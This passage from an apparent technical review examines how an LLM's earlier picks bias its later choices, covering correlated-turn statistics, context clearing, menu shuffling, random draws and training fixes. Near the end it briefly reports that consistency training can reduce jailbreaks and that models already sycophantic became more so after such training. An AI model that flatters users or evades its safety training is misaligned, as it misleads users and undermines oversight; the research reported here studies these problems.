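where *n* is the number of turns and ρ is the lag-one correlation. With ρ = 0.8, 1,000 turns give 1,000 × 0.2 / 1.8 = 111. The standard error of A's share is then three times as large as it would be with 1,000 independent picks.

The formula fails when a conversation settles permanently on one option, because the correlation then stops shrinking with distance. For example, in the two-planet experiment by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek chose planet X on 50% of 20,000 trials at one setting. If those trials were independent, the standard error would be 0.35 percentage points. But they came from 200 runs, and the share of trials on which DeepSeek chose X had a standard deviation of 45 points across runs, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The 20,000 choices therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 250 independent choices would.

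Earlier picks can also make a model less likely to repeat an option. When Foster asked models to choose evenly between two options and showed them their previous picks, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-turn sequences contained exactly five of each. Independent picks would produce an even split in about 12 of the 48. Each option's share therefore varied less across sequences than it would with independent picks, even though each pick was easy to predict from the one before.

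### Resampling whole conversations

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To preserve the dependence between turns, it should draw whole conversations:

1. From *m* conversations, draw *m* at random, allowing repeats, and keep every turn of each.
2. Calculate the result of interest, such as A's share or the average length of a run.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

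Foster resampled whole ten-turn sequences. Resampling individual turns would break up the runs and usually make the result look too certain. Armstrong resampled topics, because questions about the same topic are related even when they appear in separate conversations.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examined how often this problem affects research on conversations. Schessl looked for links between 66 measures of the text and labels such as whether a reply was manipulative, using 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations between people and chatbots. An analysis that treated turns as independent found 81 significant links. Only 47 remained after Schessl applied both the formula above and a bootstrap over whole conversations, a loss of 42%.

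Schessl also checked whether links found in 152 of the conversations reappeared in the other 50. Of the links that had passed the stricter tests, 57% reappeared (25 of 44), compared with 30% of those that had passed only the simple test (9 of 30). The correction therefore helped to identify more reliable results. But nine links that had failed the stricter tests also reappeared, so failing those tests doesn't prove a link false.

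The 42% figure is specific to this collection and these measures, none of which concerned picks from a menu. Schessl also says that ignoring dependence always makes evidence look stronger than it is, but Foster's alternating models are a counterexample for estimates of an average share. Still, ignoring dependence seems common. Of the roughly 30 papers Schessl surveyed that reported statistics on individual turns, only four dealt with it at all.

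Whole conversations may not be independent either. Schessl's 202 conversations came from just five people, and each person's habits could make their conversations similar. If a developer runs 20 forest stories from each of ten opening scenes, stories that share an opening are also related. The bootstrap should then resample the ten openings, keeping all 20 stories with each. Adding openings will usually improve the estimate more than adding stories to the same openings.

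## Reducing the effect of earlier selections in interactive systems

A developer can reduce a history effect by changing the context, the menu, how the program makes the final choice, or the model itself. Changing the context is usually easiest and has the most evidence. But it can backfire, because a model that no longer sees its earlier picks may return to its default choice.

### Taking earlier picks out of the context

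When the items are separate, like essays, the simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each one. Temkit recommends this for every important decision. If that costs too much, the developer can at least do it for items where the model's verdict is uncertain.

The usual fallback is to keep one conversation and mix the items so that neither verdict dominates. Temkit recommends this too, but the results give it little support. In the 21-item conversations described earlier, mixing the good and bad items removed the trend in the verdicts, but the average shift from separate judgements was larger than with sorted items (−0.116 versus −0.015). In a small test on GPT-4.1 Nano, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 or 0.3 didn't reduce the shift either.

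In an interactive story, the model needs to know about earlier events, such as that a bridge is down, but it may not need its own earlier replies in full. Huang and colleagues took real conversations and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5, acting as judge, often rated the new responses at least as highly as those written with the full transcript, and the context was about an eighth as long. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well. Deleting all earlier messages, including the user's, lowered quality substantially. Removing context would probably lower quality more in a story, because few turns in a story make sense on their own, while about 36% of the later requests in these conversations did.

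Removing replies can also do harm. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Among the 1,924 tasks with a pass-or-fail score, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures, which raised the success rate from 69% to 75%. Average scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required function calls and fell by 13 on programming tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code.

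Repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the original length gave the same average gain, so a shorter context can't explain the improvement. But some of the individual changes were probably due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of their strongest single-reply edits three times each at temperature 0, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

These results favour removing only the harmful replies, but those are hard to identify in advance. In conversations that had gone badly, Li and colleagues found that replacing a single reply changed nothing in 58% of cases, helped in 32% and made things worse in 11%. How recent a reply was barely predicted its effect. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to drop earlier replies. It kept over 99% of the full transcript's performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

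### Conversational inertia and periodic clearing

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that act repeatedly in games and simulated environments. They call a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies *conversational inertia*.

Researchers found that when a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, it attended unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies, and likewise for other positions. This pattern appears as diagonal stripes on a grid of new tokens against old ones. They measured it by averaging attention across the heads in the last layer and adding up the attention within five tokens of each matching position. As the history grew, the share of attention going to the model's earlier replies also grew, while the share going to messages from the environment stayed about the same.

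The pattern is consistent with copying but doesn't prove that attention to the matching place causes repetition. Replies in a fixed format have similar words in similar places, so an induction head that matches words could produce the same stripes. Wan and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have identified the cause. A stronger test would be to block attention to the matching places and check whether the model repeats itself less.

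One remedy, called Clip Context, periodically deletes most of the history. Each round consists of an observation and the model's reply. When the twelfth round arrives, the program deletes all but that one, so the model sees between one and eleven rounds, or six on average. A *sliding window* of six rounds gives the model the same average amount of history but never clears most of it at once.

The researchers tested both methods in eight environments, including a maze, household tasks, online shopping and hangman. The table shows average scores out of 100.

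| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Summaries | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from shortening the history, whatever the method. Clearing beat the sliding window by 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.1 for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.6 for Llama. The standard error of Qwen's averages was about 0.6, so if Llama's scores vary as much, its 0.6-point gain could easily be noise.

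A maze test with forced histories shows why clearing can work better than a window. Sixty-four runs started from the same square with four forced moves already in the context. After an efficient history (left, left, up, up), the model did well. After a wasteful one (right, left, right, left), it scored 3.1 with a six-round window and 32.8 with clearing. The forced moves soon dropped out of the window, but by then the model had probably made similar moves of its own, which kept the pattern in the window.

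### What clearing costs

Clearing the history too often also lowers the score. When the program kept one round after each clearing, Qwen3-8B scored 62.2 with clearing at the second round and 68.9 with clearing at the twelfth. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with its full history than with clearing on household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and shopping (45.5 against 39.8), where it may have needed a record of what it had already searched.

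A summary can preserve such facts, but it can also introduce errors. In a web research test, Wan and colleagues compared clearing the whole history with replacing it with a summary. With summaries, the model answered 64% of the questions before it ran out of steps, and 37% of those answers were right. Without them, it answered 29% before running out, and 56% of those were right. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to overconfident summaries, but a model that answers more questions before running out of steps will probably attempt harder ones. Summaries also led to more correct answers within the step limit (24% of all questions against 16%). Total scores were 27.7 with summaries and 25.0 without, a difference within the margin of error.

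In the 15 failed cases the researchers examined, nearly half of the summaries left out approaches that had already failed. In the forest story, a summary should therefore mention that the ridge path ended at a cliff. It should probably not mention that the traveller has followed the river eleven times, because that would put the repetition back into the context.

Periodic clearing takes less computing time than a sliding window. A server can store its work on the beginning of a text and reuse it if the next request begins the same way. A sliding window drops its oldest round every turn, so the beginning keeps changing. With periodic clearing, the beginning stays the same between clearings, and Wan and colleagues measured input processing as two to seven times faster.

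A user may also want some of the consistency that clearing removes. If the traveller has become a character who loves water, following the river again is good storytelling. The developer can write that trait into the standing instructions so that it remains whenever the past picks are cleared.

### Changing the menu

Clearing the history doesn't remove a model's preference for a letter or a position, so the same menu can start the same run of repeated choices again. Shuffling the options every turn doesn't remove that preference either, but it keeps the preference from always favouring the same option. For example, a model that always picked the top line of a shuffled menu of three forest paths would take each path about a third of the time.

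The program can also change the transcript to record the event, such as "The traveller reached the mill," instead of "Choice: A." Once the program shuffles the texts among the letters, A means the river on one turn and the ridge on the next, so the recorded letter isn't useful to the model and gives it a label to copy. The model could still copy the content of a recorded event.

A developer can go further by giving each option a new identifier on every turn, such as a pair of arbitrary letters, so that no earlier identifier appears on the new menu. This may slightly lower accuracy, as scrambled letters did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the developer should test it first. Correcting for the model's average letter preference may also help, but it requires the model's probabilities and doesn't address the influence of earlier selections. These changes don't have to affect a human player, because the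 program can show the player a stable order and shuffle the options only for the model.

### Letting the program draw

When several options are equally good, the model can decide which are acceptable and the program can pick one of them with a random-number generator. This avoids asking the model to choose randomly, which the models in Foster's experiment did unreliably without a random-number tool. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute because it did little to make models explore in bandit tasks.

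Random draws also produce short runs. In twelve draws from three equally likely paths, there is a 62% chance that some path comes up at least three times in a row. If this would bother players, the program can shuffle the three paths, use each once and then reshuffle. No path then comes up more than twice in a row, and each appears exactly four times in twelve turns. Players can predict the last path in each group of three, which is harmless in a story, but the same predictability would be a serious flaw in a security patrol.

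A draw is suitable only when the options are about equal. If the ridge leads to a cliff, the program should exclude it before drawing. If the traveller is looking for the path with the most food, an even draw would ignore everything the traveller has learned.

### Training against long histories

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist their own histories, with a method they call *Context Preference Learning*. It needs no rewards or expert examples:

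1. At a given point in a task, the model chooses one action after reading the full history and another after reading only recent rounds.
2. If the two actions differ, the researchers label the short-history action as preferred and the long-history action as rejected.
3. They carry out the long-history action, so that the following examples come from the kind of history that produces repetition.
4. They train the model to favour the preferred action when it reads only the short history.

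The training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(*D*_new − *D*_old)),

where *D* is the log-odds of the preferred action against the rejected one, and "old" and "new" refer to the model before and after training. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and β, here 0.01, sets the scale. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred action from where it started.

The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each environment and trained about 0.4% of the model's parameters. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, so training alone helped less than clearing alone. Llama hardly changed (59.2 to 59.8 with clearing, 48.3 to 47.9 without). Before training, Qwen had repeated its last action on 28% of turns in a crafting game and Llama on 6%, which may explain why Qwen improved more.

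Training reduced attention to the matching places by more than 10%, a larger drop than for earlier replies in general. This makes the copying explanation more plausible, but training could have changed both attention and behaviour without one causing the other. The method also assumes that the action chosen with a short history is usually better. In a task that depends on an early clue, training may favour an action that ignores the clue.

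### Training towards the single-turn answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied a related problem they call *contextual inertia*, in which a model sticks to its earlier reasoning after the user adds or corrects information. Using GPT-4o to classify errors, they attributed 70–90% of wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because they selected problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once.

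Their training method uses that single-turn ability as an anchor. They keep conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the complete question in one message. For each conversation, the model writes *G* final replies, and each reply earns

reward = *V* + *S*/*G*.

*V* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *S* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model would give the reply's tokens after reading the complete question in one message. A reply therefore scores higher if it resembles what the model would have written without the earlier conversation.

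The researchers trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics and programming. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 60–88% of each improvement, and the anchor added the rest. After training, the final replies still closely resembled the previous ones when the history was good but less so when it was misleading, which is an advantage over deleting the history.

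The anchor also worked almost as well without *V*, so Chen and colleagues suggest using it where answers cannot be checked automatically. Stories cannot be checked this way, but the single-turn answer in a story is simply the model's default choice. If that default is to follow the river, this training could make the model follow it more often.

### Training a model to ignore cues

An older method trains a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues recorded GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to plain questions, then trained it to give the same responses when a user had suggested an answer. The training reduced the effect of such suggestions by 86% on new tasks. It also reduced the effect of eight other biases by an average of 37%.

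Two of those eight biases are especially relevant to menus. A wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn raised the rate of that answer by 33 percentage points before training and 25 after. Position bias barely changed, with the model reversing its choice between two texts in 51% of cases before training and 49% after. Further training without any cues did just as well. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to ignore an explicit hint, but that the order of a list contains no such text to ignore.

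Later researchers extended the idea. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training on a model's outputs with training on its internal activity, and found that training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists reducing drift in a model's persona as another application.

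In the most thorough comparison, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of the method. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they also reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. In the forest story, a model trained this way might stop copying an arbitrary pick, but it might also ignore an earlier pick that had led to food.

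The training worked best when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in the training data. Past picks also come before the latest options in an interactive system, so the training may help there too. However, the benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of cue, including a planted earlier answer. One version also gave Gemma a new bias toward D, which it chose on 54% of questions when there was no cue.

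These methods generally use the model's answer without the cue as the target, even if that answer is biased. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) addresses this kind of risk. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which models that were already sycophantic became more so after consistency training.

Training is a last resort for most developers because it requires a model they can modify. Editing the model's internal state to remove the record of an earlier answer has the same requirement. Developers also need to check the results on cases where the history is useful.

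### When the user keeps picking the same option

When a player chooses from menus the model writes, the player's earlier choices may change what the model offers next. After the player has chosen the river eight times, the model might offer a boat, a ford and a fishing village, and might list first the option most related to the river.

There is very little direct evidence on how to reduce the effect of earlier selections. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed when they replayed conversations, so their results don't capture how the user's replies might have changed. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model followed its own earlier narrative instead of a new instruction. In one, a user introduced a new location into a story and the model confused it with an old one. This suggests that a story can be hard to redirect, but it doesn't measure how repeated picks affect later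 menus.

The possible feedback between menus and choices can make a player's taste look stronger than it is. Suppose two of the three options on every menu follow the river. A player who chooses at random will pick a river option eight times in a row about once in 26 attempts, compared with once in 6,561 if only one option followed it. A model that interprets those eight picks as a preference may offer even more river options.

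A developer could test for this by writing two histories with the same location and supplies for the traveller, one in which the player always chose the river and one with mixed choices, and comparing how many river options appear on the next menu. Clearing the model's replies wouldn't remove the effect if the player's own messages stayed in the context. A developer shouldn't necessarily remove it, since a player who likes the river may be glad to see more of it. Reserving one place on each menu for something different would let that player keep choosing the river and still have something else to choose.

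### A redesigned forest menu

In the original story, the model received the full transcript every turn, including lines such as "Choice: A", and then chose from the same three lettered paths. The redesign below combines several of the remedies, but no experiment has tested them together.

The program first replaces most of the transcript with a short note on the state of the story:

> The traveller is at the old mill with two days of food. The bridge to the north has fallen. The ridge is open, but fog is coming in.

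The note contains facts that affect the next step and leaves out how often the traveller took each path. The program also keeps the latest exchange to preserve the narrator's style and clears older exchanges every twelve turns.

It then shuffles the paths and gives them new identifiers:

- **QF.** Take the ridge
- **ZM.** Follow the river
- **KT.** Cut through the trees

The program asks the model whether each path fits the story rather than which is best, so a slight preference for the river can't decide every turn. If all three paths fit, the program picks one at random. If fog has made the ridge impassable, it picks at random from the other two. The program then sends the model the result in a second call and asks it to narrate what happens.

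While all three paths remain acceptable, earlier picks can't affect the draw, so the same path is very unlikely to be drawn twelve times in a row. This can still happen if the model repeatedly rejects the other two, so the program should record which paths the model accepted on each turn. If it accepted only the river on all twelve turns, the developer should check the story or the model's judgements, because the draw had only one option.

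The redesign needs two calls per turn when one might have been enough, though each has a shorter context. It also gives up the model's judgement about which acceptable path would make the best story. If that judgement matters, the program can draw a path at random only when the model gives the paths similar ratings in several shuffled orders, and otherwise let the model choose.
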